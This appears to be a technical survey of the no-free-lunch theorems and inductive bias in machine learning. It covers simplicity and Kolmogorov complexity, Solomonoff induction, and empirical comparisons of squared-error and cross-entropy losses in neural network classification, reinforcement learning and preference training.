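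Overlap between training and test inputs makes learners' average errors differ, but only in proportion to the overlap. Let p be the coverage, the probability that a new input already occurred in training, and suppose the labels are noise-free. Averaged over all targets, a learner that memorises its examples has a standard error of (1 − p)/2, and one that contradicts them has (1 + p)/2. With 50 training cases and 32 possible inputs, as in Schaffer's experiments, p is about 0.8, so these errors are about 0.1 and 0.9. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a million examples, p is less than one in a million.

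Baxter argued that the theorem does not apply even when the input space is very large, because test inputs can still repeat training inputs, however rarely. He is right about the theorem's conditions, but if the probability of a repeat is one in a million, the average advantage of memorising is only one in a million.

Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, used small overlaps to argue against pessimism. They proved that the off-training-set error of any hypothesis differs from its standard error by at most p. This follows because the standard error is a weighted average:

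standard error = (1 − p) × (error on unseen inputs) + p × (error on seen inputs).

Subtracting the error on unseen inputs leaves p times the difference between the two errors on the right, and that difference cannot exceed 1.

The coverage p depends on the unknown source, but repeats in the data help to estimate it. If a small set of inputs made up most of what the source produces, a sample would probably contain many repeats, so a sample with few repeats suggests that p is small. Roos and colleagues used this reasoning to derive upper limits on the difference between the two errors, and calculated them at 95% confidence for public data sets.

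| Data set | Cases | Repeated inputs | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 5,000 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.096 |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 0.351 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.650 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 1.0 |

A limit of 1 excludes nothing, so the method is useful only for data with few repeats. When the method works, any guarantee about standard error also holds for unseen inputs, with a small allowance added. Roos and colleagues concluded that the no-free-lunch theorems are valid but that people had interpreted them too pessimistically.

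One such guarantee covers a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes from a finite set F, where F is fixed before the learner sees the data. If the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as the test cases, the learner's expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most √(ln|F| / (2n)), whatever the target is. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.019.

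This guarantee holds for every target, even though all learners tie on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how both can be true in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. If all targets are equally likely and the input space is large, nearly all hypotheses in F have an error close to one half. The learner still finds one of the best hypotheses in F, but even the best is hardly better than guessing.

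Wolpert denies that such guarantees justify preferring one learner over another, however large the input space is. The guarantees hold the target fixed and average over training sets, but a user knows the training set and not the target. Given the actual training set, the expected error on unseen inputs still depends on which targets are likely.

Both sides are right about the mathematics, but what we can conclude from a good fit depends on what we assume about targets. Suppose that one of 1,000 hypotheses listed in advance gives the right label for at least 60% of 10,000 different training inputs. If all targets were equally likely, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10⁸³. Someone certain that all targets are equally likely should still expect an error of one half on new inputs. But anyone who had thought there was even a small chance that one of these hypotheses describes the domain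 well should now think that far more probable.

### The even average over targets

Rao and colleagues proposed weighting each target by its probability, where Schaffer had averaged over targets evenly. They called the result expected generalisation performance. It is conserved only if the probabilities have certain symmetries, and they saw no reason to assume those symmetries in advance.

An uneven distribution can still produce a tie. In the three-input example, suppose only the four targets with an even number of 1s can occur, each with probability 1/4. After a learner sees one label, each of the other two is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all learners tie. After seeing two labels, a learner that knows the rule can work out the third without error. To break the tie, the world's structure has to connect the training inputs to those outside the training set.

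Wolpert argues that users of a learner must show that the true distribution favours it before they claim a formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who has given no reason to think that the universe has an objective distribution of learning problems, let alone a uniform one. They contrast his later position with a weaker one from 1992, when he argued only that pure reasoning cannot rule out a universe in which every target is equally likely, and so that learners might perform equally well.

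Wolpert's average over all possible distributions still assumes a uniform prior. With eight targets, for example, symmetry gives each one an average probability of 1/8, so Schurz regards the average as the same uniform prior at a higher level.

Schurz also defends meta-induction, a method of prediction that needs no assumption about which sequences of events are likely. It averages the predictions of other methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. For losses such as squared error, it does at least as well in the long run as every method whose predictions it has access to, though it may do slightly worse at first. The uniform prior gives zero total probability to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods, so this advantage does not affect average performance under that prior. The advantage comes from combining the methods and does not show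 that any of them is good.

### Learners that take a model as an input

The theorem treats a learner as a fixed map from data to hypotheses, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a data-only algorithm. They argue that many standard methods are better understood as taking two inputs, the data and a model. The model is a set of hypotheses, or a prior over them, that the user supplies for the particular problem. For example, picking the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes is impossible until the user specifies which hypotheses to consider. The method and a specified model together form a data-only algorithm, so the theorem applies to the combination.

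This view draws on a debate about David Hume's argument that all inference from past to future assumes that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this assumption without circular reasoning. Elliott Sober replied that every such inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly deny that a general-purpose learning method must rest on one grand assumption about the world. They argue that each use of the method needs a local assumption, which the user makes by choosing the model.

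Sterkenburg and Grünwald then ask whether a method makes good use of whatever model it is given. With enough data, picking the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes leads to nearly the best hypothesis in the model, while picking the one with the most leads to nearly the worst. The same bound, √(ln|F| / 2n), applies to both. They conclude that minimising mistakes is justified relative to the model and maximising them is not.

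A similar argument distinguishes cross-validation from anti-cross-validation. In a simple version of cross-validation, a learner trains m candidate methods on half of n examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half. The chosen method's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), which is about 0.015 for ten candidates and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that makes the most mistakes, so its expected error approaches that of the worst candidate.

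This does not answer Hume, because the user still has to justify the model, and any earlier inference that supports the model rests on its own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and say it returns us to the ordinary problem of induction, which is not specific to machine learning.

### Does this justification extend to cost functions?

The argument does justify some choices between cost functions. For a user who wants few mistakes, for example, it supports minimising the number of training mistakes rather than the negative of that number. But researchers usually compare two sensible losses, such as cross-entropy and squared error, and the argument gives much less reason to choose one of these over the other.

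If the model contains only the two spam filters from the earlier example, and their ten emails are typical, minimising mistakes selects filter A and minimising cross-entropy selects filter B. Each filter is better by the measure used to select it, so a guarantee about cross-entropy does not ensure few mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that, in practice, minimising a substitute such as the logistic loss often leads to fewer mistakes than minimising mistakes directly. Their bound for minimising mistakes does not explain this.

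In Bayesian learning, the cost function is part of the model, because it follows from the noise model and the prior. A justification that takes the model as given provides no reason to prefer squared error to absolute error, because the user already made that choice by picking a noise model. The choice can matter a great deal, because when a probabilistic model is wrong but still contains useful predictors, Bayesian learning sometimes fails to settle on the best of them, however much data it receives.

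Deep learning poses a further difficulty because its set of hypotheses is too large for the bound to be informative. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 settings. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 15, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that deep learning has no crisp separation between the learning method and its inductive bias, because the search procedure selects among the many settings that fit the data.

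The cross-validation bound avoids this difficulty because it depends on the number of candidates, not the size of the networks. A designer could train the same network with ten cost functions and keep the trained network that does best on held-out examples. In any domain, that network would on average do almost as well as the best of the ten, provided that new cases come from the same source as the held-out examples. This benefit comes from testing on fresh data and would hold for any ten cost functions.

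## Do real problems share enough structure for one bias to suit most of them?

A short program can print a million zeros, but hardly any string of a million coin flips has a program much shorter than the string. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most n − k bits, so the fraction of strings with a program at least k bits shorter than the string is less than 2¹⁻ᵏ. Fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ by 100 bits.

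An even average over all targets is therefore almost entirely an average over targets with no short description. If the problems people meet are mostly simple, a preference for simple hypotheses could suit most of them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024, first posted in 2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real data are mostly simple and that neural networks are biased towards simplicity too.

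### How far real data can be compressed

No program can compute K(x) for every x, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues used the standard program bzip2 to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, the compressed file was 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling.

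A classifier has to predict labels, and a trained classifier can also compress them. In an efficient code based on the classifier's probabilities, the length of the compressed labels is its total cross-entropy in bits, so training on cross-entropy shortens them. A complete description must also include the classifier, which gives the limit

K(Y | X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c]/n.

Here K(Y | X) is the complexity of the n labels given the inputs, CE is the average cross-entropy, K(p) is the complexity of the classifier, and c is a small constant. Suppose 50,000 pictures are divided equally among ten classes. Listing the labels takes about 20.8 kilobytes. A classifier with an average cross-entropy of 0.5 reduces this to 4.5 kilobytes, which leaves about 16 kilobytes for describing the classifier.

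An ordinary network takes far more space than that. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained networks that could vary in only 250 to 5,000 directions, instead of in every weight separately, and stored the results at low precision. They used these networks to compress the labels of most of their data tables, and of two standard sets of small photographs, to well below the length of a direct listing. Random labels almost certainly could not be compressed this way. Goldblum and colleagues prove that no classifier with a description much shorter than such labels can fit them appreciably better than chance.

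### Vision networks on tables

Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, so they treat neighbouring pixels as related and apply the same pattern detectors across the whole picture. Goldblum and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on tables of data, such as advert clicks and flight delays, by turning each feature into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation in these images, but the networks still predicted new cases well.

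To explain this, they used a limit on the error that depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the network's length in bits, in a code chosen before training. Counting every setting of a million 32-bit weights gave a useless limit of about 15 for 50,000 examples. If the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, the last term is only 0.26. In the experiments with tables, the limit came close to the measured error, and Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the networks' success.

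The limit explains why a compressible network that fits its training data also does well on new data, but not why a compressible network fits these tables in the first place, which is a fact about the tables. Good predictions also do not show that the bias was the best one available. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* cites work by Teney and colleagues, who argue that the simplicity bias of common networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables.

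### Language models and simple sequences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, so it also assigns one to any sequence of numbers. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a 2020 family of language models, on sequences built from the position i, the number 2, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

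GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so another test used an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model. Each model generated 100,000 binary sequences, each 100 symbols long. The complexity of a sequence was the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
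| Trained GPT-2, small | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

The untrained models differ from coin flips too consistently for it to be chance, but the difference is less than 1% of that for the trained models. On this test, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from the training text. The result is good evidence that human text has simple patterns, but much weaker evidence that networks favour them before seeing any data.

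### One learner for small and large samples

Designers often choose a small model when they have little data and a large one when they have a lot. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one flexible model with a penalty on complexity can work in both cases. They fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on the squared coefficients that grew with the degree of each term. These polynomials were at least about as accurate as a low-degree polynomial on small samples, and as an unpenalised high-degree one on large samples. But they set the penalty's strength to 0.01 for two simpler targets and to 0.001 for a complicated one, so some knowledge of the target went into the cost function.

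They also combined a small image classifier, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, either ViT or Swin. The combined score was c times the large network's score plus (1 − c) times the small network's, and the cost function included a penalty λc² that favoured the small network. The table gives accuracy on test images. ImageNet is a much larger collection than the two CIFAR sets.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
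|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The combinations nearly matched the better of their two parts in five of the six cases. The exception was GoogLeNet with ViT on CIFAR-100, which was about three points less accurate than GoogLeNet alone. All three collections consist of photographs, so the experiment shows that one learner can handle different amounts of data but does not test whether it can handle different domains.

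### Simple in which language?

K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. That constant matters little for very long data. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any particular data set, a suitable choice of language can make the difference as large as one likes. Schaffer's change of attributes, which turned parity into a single attribute, had the same effect on the size of a tree.

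Every predictor favours simplicity in some language, namely one that gives the shortest descriptions to the predictor's most probable outcomes. The claim that networks and real data share a preference for simplicity therefore means little until someone specifies the language. Goldblum and colleagues specified bzip2 and Python, which were not designed around their data sets. Their results show that real data are simple in languages that people find useful, but do not explain why those languages should suit the next problem.

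Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this case but ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" If the answer is that this kind of simplicity has worked before, that assumes future problems will resemble past ones, and the no-free-lunch result for learning from earlier problems applies. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. Someone without the text of *Hamlet* needs a long description to reproduce it. Someone with internet access needs only a short command to download it, so the play is simple relative to the information available to them.

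### Solomonoff induction and its guarantee

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that an ideal learner should combine the predictions of all programs. In the usual version, a program of n bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, then gains or loses influence according to how well it predicts. This resembles meta-induction, except that the pool contains every possible program.

The guarantee follows from one inequality. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that program i assigns to the data x, and let wᵢ be the program's starting weight. The mixture assigns x the probability ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢνᵢ(x), which is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total cross-entropy exceeds program i's by at most log(1/wᵢ). This excess is called regret. For a 1,000-bit program, it is at most about 1,000 bits, however long the data are and whatever they contain.

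Ebtekar and colleagues let every program also consult a store of background information, q, which could be a snapshot of the web. Call the resulting mixture M^q, and let μ_p be a rival predictor with code p. They prove that

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ KM^q(x) − KM^(p,q)(x) + constant.

L is the total cross-entropy on the data x. KM^q(x) is −log M^q(x), roughly the number of bits needed to describe x given q, and KM^(p,q)(x) is the same quantity given both p and q. The right-hand side is therefore the number of bits that the rival's code saves in describing x beyond what q already saves. A rival can do much better only if its code contains extra information about the data, as it would if someone had written next year's share prices into it. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information.

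This guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple. If the data are random, the mixture predicts badly, but so does every rival without inside information. On the 19-hour clock, a short program can pick the straight line given only that 4 goes to 4. No comparably short program would pick the cubic before it had all three observations. Preferring the straight line is still a bias, but there is a reason for it that does not depend on straight lines being common.

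### What remains in practice

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can work out in general which other programs will eventually produce an output. No computable learner can have the same guarantee either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg presents a short version. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a program that builds the same sequence predicts every digit perfectly, so the predictor's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

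Time-limited approximations of Solomonoff induction exist, but they lose its guarantee against all computable rivals. Sterkenburg adds that any actual learning method counts as an approximation for some choice of language and time limit. Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out very little, and a designer still has to decide which biases suit the problem.

The size of the regret also matters. A total of 1,000 bits averages 0.001 bits per prediction over a million yes-or-no predictions, but ten bits per prediction over 100. A learner that always predicts 50:50 loses only one bit per prediction, so the guarantee is useless for the shorter run. Background information can make it useful again by shortening the rival's description, perhaps to a command that fetches an existing program, but much of the specialised bias is then in the background information.

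Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that leading AI systems may roughly approximate universal induction, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. Their theorem compares predictors only by cross-entropy, so it does not show that cross-entropy is a better training loss than any other.

### Whether simplicity predicts accuracy

The theorems that connect simplicity with good predictions, such as the one by Blumer and colleagues, concern classes of hypotheses. In the general version, a class is simple if it can fit few patterns of labels. The number of adjustable parameters can be a misleading measure of this simplicity. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but they can fit every pattern of labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

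Recent explanations of neural networks instead rely on the simplicity of the single function that training selects. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* finds no comparable theorem for single functions, and argues that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle. It considers several defences of the assumption: the world could be simple, people could collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns to find, or simplicity could help only in particular domains, for reasons specific to each.

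Sterkenburg (2026) defends one kind of simplicity preference in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* without assuming that the truth is simple. A designer arranges classes of hypotheses in a sequence, such as polynomials of increasing degree, and the learner minimises training error plus a penalty for the flexibility of the class. This gives guarantees about the true error of the chosen hypothesis. A learner that ignores flexibility cannot have these guarantees when the classes together are too rich. But the guarantees hold for any suitable sequence, including one that puts strange cubics before straight lines, so they justify having a penalty, while the choice of sequence still depends on what the designer expects of the domain.

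### Larger trees with the same fit

Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, used real data to test the claim that if two classifiers give the same answers on the training set, the simpler one will more often be the better predictor of new cases. Schaffer's comparisons of pruned and unpruned trees could not test this directly, because pruning changes a tree's fit to the training data as well as its size.

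Webb took decision trees from C4.5 and added branches only in regions that contained no training cases, so the trees' answers on the training set stayed the same. In one illustration, C4.5 labels every case with A ≤ 5 positive, based on three positive training cases. No training case has both A ≤ 5 and B > 5, but all five training cases with B > 5 are negative. A new case in the empty region therefore resembles three positive cases on A and five negative cases on B, so Webb's program adds a branch that labels the region negative.

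The larger trees were more accurate on average across a range of tasks from the UCI repository. This is strong evidence against using the number of branches as a general guide to accuracy, but it does not show that complexity itself improves accuracy. Webb chose the extra branches by assuming that similar cases tend to belong to the same class, another bias that happened to suit these tasks. On a later web page, *Decision tree grafting*, Webb compares the effect to bagging, which reduces variance by combining trees trained on resampled data. The extra branches may therefore have helped by making predictions less dependent on the particular training set.

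The result also does not count against every measure of simplicity. Webb is concerned with the size of the written classifier, and notes that two rules with the same meaning can differ in length. Webb also accepts practical reasons for preferring small classifiers, which are easier to understand and use.

Webb agrees that real tasks differ from random ones, partly because, as Schaffer noted, people choose attributes they expect to be informative. Webb also cites a 1993 study by Holte in which very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex trees on several UCI tasks, although they never beat the trees. Both points suggest that real problems share some structure, partly because people put it there, but neither shows that choosing the simplest hypothesis is the best way to exploit it.

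### A bias that suits almost every domain

If real problems shared enough structure, some cost functions would be good choices for almost all of them without being better in general. In the earlier example with nine flips of a 60–40 coin, the lowered threshold for heads beat the majority rule only on coins that favour heads. If 95% of the coins in circulation favour heads, the lowered threshold is right 94% of the time on average, against 73% for the majority rule. Anyone who knew this should use the lowered threshold, but its advantage depends on the mix of coins. If the share favouring heads fell below about two-thirds, the majority rule would do better.

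A penalty on complexity could be in the same position. A designer without special knowledge of a problem would then have good reason to start with it. The penalty would still succeed because it suits the domain, but the domain would include most of the problems people apply learners to.

The evidence that real problems share a simple structure is mainly relevant to choosing penalties and network designs, which rank hypotheses. The choice of loss depends more on the noise and on what the user wants to predict. Noise could have a common structure too. If most errors were sums of many small independent effects, they would be roughly Gaussian, and squared error would suit most numerical problems. But simple targets can come with any kind of noise, so simplicity alone does not favour squared error over absolute error, or cross-entropy over either.

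## Does any loss win consistently when neural networks are compared?

Most people who train a neural network to classify use cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared it with squared error on 28 tasks, most of them a combination of one network and one data set. Squared error did at least as well on 22 of them, including 12 of 14 language tasks and 7 of 8 speech-recognition tasks, though many people believe cross-entropy leads to fewer mistakes. Cross-entropy was slightly ahead on images.

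### Squared error and cross-entropy in classification

Hui and Belkin averaged five runs with different random starting weights for each result. They kept the network designs and settings that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, and made a few changes for squared error. They adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and removed the softmax, the final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. For most tasks with 42 or more classes, they also rescaled the loss. If the right class is c, the rescaled loss is

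ℓ = (1/C) [k(f_c − M)² + Σ_{i≠c} f_i²],

where C is the number of classes and f_i is the network's score for class i. Setting k and M to 1 gives ordinary squared error, with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. With 1,000 classes, a network that scores every class zero then has a loss of only 0.001, so it has little to gain by finding the right class. Hui and Belkin set k to 15 and M to 30 for such tasks, which raises that loss to 13.5.

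| Task | Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC), accuracy | BERT | **83.8%** | 82.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), accuracy | BERT | **94.0%** | 93.9% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (enwik8), accuracy | Transformer-XL | 76.7% | **77.5%** |
| Audiobooks (Librispeech), word errors | VGG+BLSTM | **9.8%** | 10.6% |
| Audiobooks (Librispeech), word errors | Transformer | 9.4% | **9.2%** |
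| Photographs (ImageNet), accuracy | ResNet-50 | **76.2%** | 76.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), accuracy | EfficientNet | 74.6% | **77.0%** |

Squared error won most of the comparisons with cross-entropy, but mostly by small margins. Excluding a more lenient score for ImageNet, it won 17 of the 27 comparisons of accuracy or error rate, tied five and lost five, and 11 of the wins were by 0.4 percentage points or less. Of the six larger wins, three were on MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs, and two were the word and character error rates of a single speech model. That model trained for 30 passes through the data with squared error but only 20 with cross-entropy. When it trained for 20 passes with each loss, squared error's lead in word error rate shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3.

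Squared error's two largest shortfalls may also be partly due to tuning. The enwik8 task has 204 classes, but Hui and Belkin did not rescale the loss there, and they list a learning rate for squared error that is one-tenth of the rate for cross-entropy. On ImageNet, EfficientNet trained with squared error classified only 75.1% of its training images correctly, against 81.4% with cross-entropy. Part of its shortfall therefore came from fitting the training data less well, rather than from reaching a worse solution among equally good fits.

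Hui and Belkin warned against concluding that squared error suits language and speech while cross-entropy suits vision. Among the vision models, only EfficientNet showed a large difference between the two losses, and they thought the other image results could change with the details of training. The Librispeech results are another reason for caution, because the better loss on that dataset depended on the network.

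Recent theory helps to explain why they had to remove the softmax. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses a simplified model with K classes that gives the right class a probability p. If the softmax stays in place, squared error multiplies the speed of learning under cross-entropy by

K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p).

If a model starts by giving every class the same probability, p = 1/K and this factor is also 1/K. With 1,000 classes, learning therefore starts 1,000 times more slowly. Changing only the loss would make squared error look much worse, but mainly because the rest of the network suited cross-entropy. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites Hui and Belkin's results as a reason to study squared error, and proves that networks trained on it can learn quickly when the classes are clearly separated. This supports squared error as a reasonable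 choice but doesn't show that it is better than cross-entropy.

### Predicting rewards by classification

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives rewards. Many agents use a value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. The prediction is a number, so designers usually train the function with squared error.

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, turned value prediction into a classification problem. They divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network give each bin a probability. The prediction was the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. To train with cross-entropy, they first had to turn each target number into probabilities for the bins. Suppose the bins are centred on whole numbers and the target is 2.3. One-hot coding puts all the probability on 2.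 Two-hot coding puts 0.7 on 2 and 0.3 on 3, so that the average is exactly 2.3. HL-Gauss spreads the probability in a bell curve around the target. With a standard deviation of 0.75 bins, it puts about 0.14 on 1, 0.46 on 2, 0.34 on 3 and 0.05 on 4.

HL-Gauss beat squared error by about 30% on Atari video games with one type of large network, by 40% on the word game Wordle and by 67% on simulated robot tasks. Farebrother and colleagues also report a 70% improvement in chess, but there they compared HL-Gauss with one-hot coding, which uses cross-entropy too. When they kept the bins but trained with squared error in another Atari test, they saw no gain, which suggests that the loss mattered more than the new output layer.

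They then looked for the conditions that favour cross-entropy. Their Atari games normally include "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time instead of taking the one the agent chose. Without sticky actions, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well. (According to the matching figure's caption, HL-Gauss wins only without sticky actions, but this contradicts the text and seems to be a mistake.) Adding random noise to the rewards also hurt squared error more than HL-Gauss. Both results fit the view that a loss succeeds by suiting its domain, because HL-Gauss's advantage depended on how noisy the domain was.

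Cross-entropy may also help by limiting the size of gradients. *XQC* (2025) points out that the gradient of squared error grows with the error, so a prediction that is wrong by 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as one that is wrong by 1. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for each bin's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so its size never exceeds 1. This could make training steadier whatever the targets are. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a cross-entropy loss was crucial to its method's success.

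Cross-entropy may also better match how agents are judged. Designers judge an agent by its rewards, and *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that a low squared error may not lead to good decisions. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average absolute error of the predicted values better controls how far an agent's behaviour falls short of the best than squared error does. It also shows that cross-entropy losses are better aligned with absolute error than squared error is. In its experiments with linear models, algorithms that used cross-entropy could outperform those that used squared error.

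*Start Classifying* (2026) tested several of these losses while training a language model with seven billion weights on maths problems. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, estimated the chance of success from each partial solution, and training reinforced attempts that did better than this estimate. The experiment changed only the critic's loss and output layer. The table shows averages over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem.

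| Critic's loss | Attempts that succeeded | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Cross-entropy, two classes (success or failure) | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| Cross-entropy, one-hot | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Cross-entropy, two-hot | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| Cross-entropy, HL-Gauss | **18.74%** | **48.06%** |

Two of the four cross-entropy versions had a lower success rate than squared error, so using cross-entropy was not enough to win. The two-class version is the more surprising of the two, because it corresponds exactly to a noise model in which each attempt either succeeds or fails. Squared error is also a proper loss, lowest on average at the true chance of success. Yet on a common set of partial solutions, the HL-Gauss critic's Brier score (squared error for probabilities) was 19.4% lower than that of the critic trained on squared error. The difference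 therefore seems to come from how well training worked, not from which predictions minimize each loss. All the models were from the Qwen family and had four or seven billion weights, so the ranking of losses might differ for other models.

### The same data with a different algorithm

Farebrother and colleagues described cross-entropy as a "drop-in" replacement for squared error. Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024), in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tried the replacement in three algorithms that learn from a fixed record of past actions. The tasks were to make simulated bodies run (Gym-MuJoCo), steer a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze) and control a robot hand (Adroit). Each entry gives the average score with squared error, then with HL-Gauss cross-entropy.

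| Tasks | ReBRAC | IQL | LB-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | 81.2 → 80.6 | 74.1 → 61.6 | 74.9 → 57.8 |
| AntMaze | 76.8 → 89.4 | 60.8 → 16.5 | 3.0 → 6.8 |
| Adroit | 58.6 → 57.8 | 37.1 → 50.3 | 31.6 → 20.4 |

On the AntMaze data, switching to cross-entropy helped ReBRAC but made IQL much worse. The domain was the same in both cases, so a loss has to suit the rest of the learner as well as the domain. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that ReBRAC coped better because it relies mainly on keeping the agent's actions close to those in the data, which depends less on how the value function is trained. ReBRAC's gain was not due to the loss alone, since the cross-entropy version also used more examples in each training step. With that setting, its value estimates had tended to diverge under squared error.

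Tarasov and colleagues then retuned the algorithms by adjusting the number and smoothing of the bins. This raised IQL's score on Gym-MuJoCo from 61.6 to 70.9, recovering most of what it had lost, but on AntMaze only from 16.5 to 17.0. A later search also varied the range of values that the bins covered. With this search, the expected score from the best of 18 settings on AntMaze was about 41 for IQL, compared with about 17 in the earlier searches. Some of the collapse therefore probably came from badly placed bins rather than from cross-entropy itself.

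### When every loss gets the same tuning

Researchers who propose a loss have good reason to tune it carefully, but less reason to tune the losses they compare it with. Two well-known studies measured how the reported gains change when all the losses are tuned equally.

The first concerned metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together and pictures of different things far apart. Papers had reported that new losses often more than doubled the accuracy of old ones. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these comparisons had also changed the network or other parts of the training, and that some had used the test data to choose settings. When they gave every loss the same network and the same kind of search for good settings, and chose those settings using data separate from the test data, they found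 that the improvements over the years were marginal at best.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did the same for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many losses for training the two networks. With enough tuning and random restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper.

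A similar dispute concerns losses for training language models on human preferences, which are recorded as pairs of answers with one preferred to the other. The most common loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is log(1 + e^(−βm)), where m measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's log probability relative to the rejected one's, and β is a constant chosen before training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives on a model with 1.5 billion weights, training with each loss five times and testing on school maths problems. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the best alternative, ORPO, averaged 53.9%. Li used a stricter threshold for significance because there were 19 comparisons, and no alternative was significantly better than DPO. One, SimPO, was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

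Li's evidence is too weak to support the conclusion that changing the loss brings negligible gains. Five runs are too few to detect even fairly large differences under such a strict test, as ORPO's four-point lead shows. A programming error had also kept the training data in the same order in every run. Li corrected it and ran five methods again, three times each. In these runs IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared error (m − 1/(2β))², averaged 52.2% against 49.1% for DPO, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. With a model of seven billion weights, DPO did better, scoring 83.9% against 81.4% for IPO.

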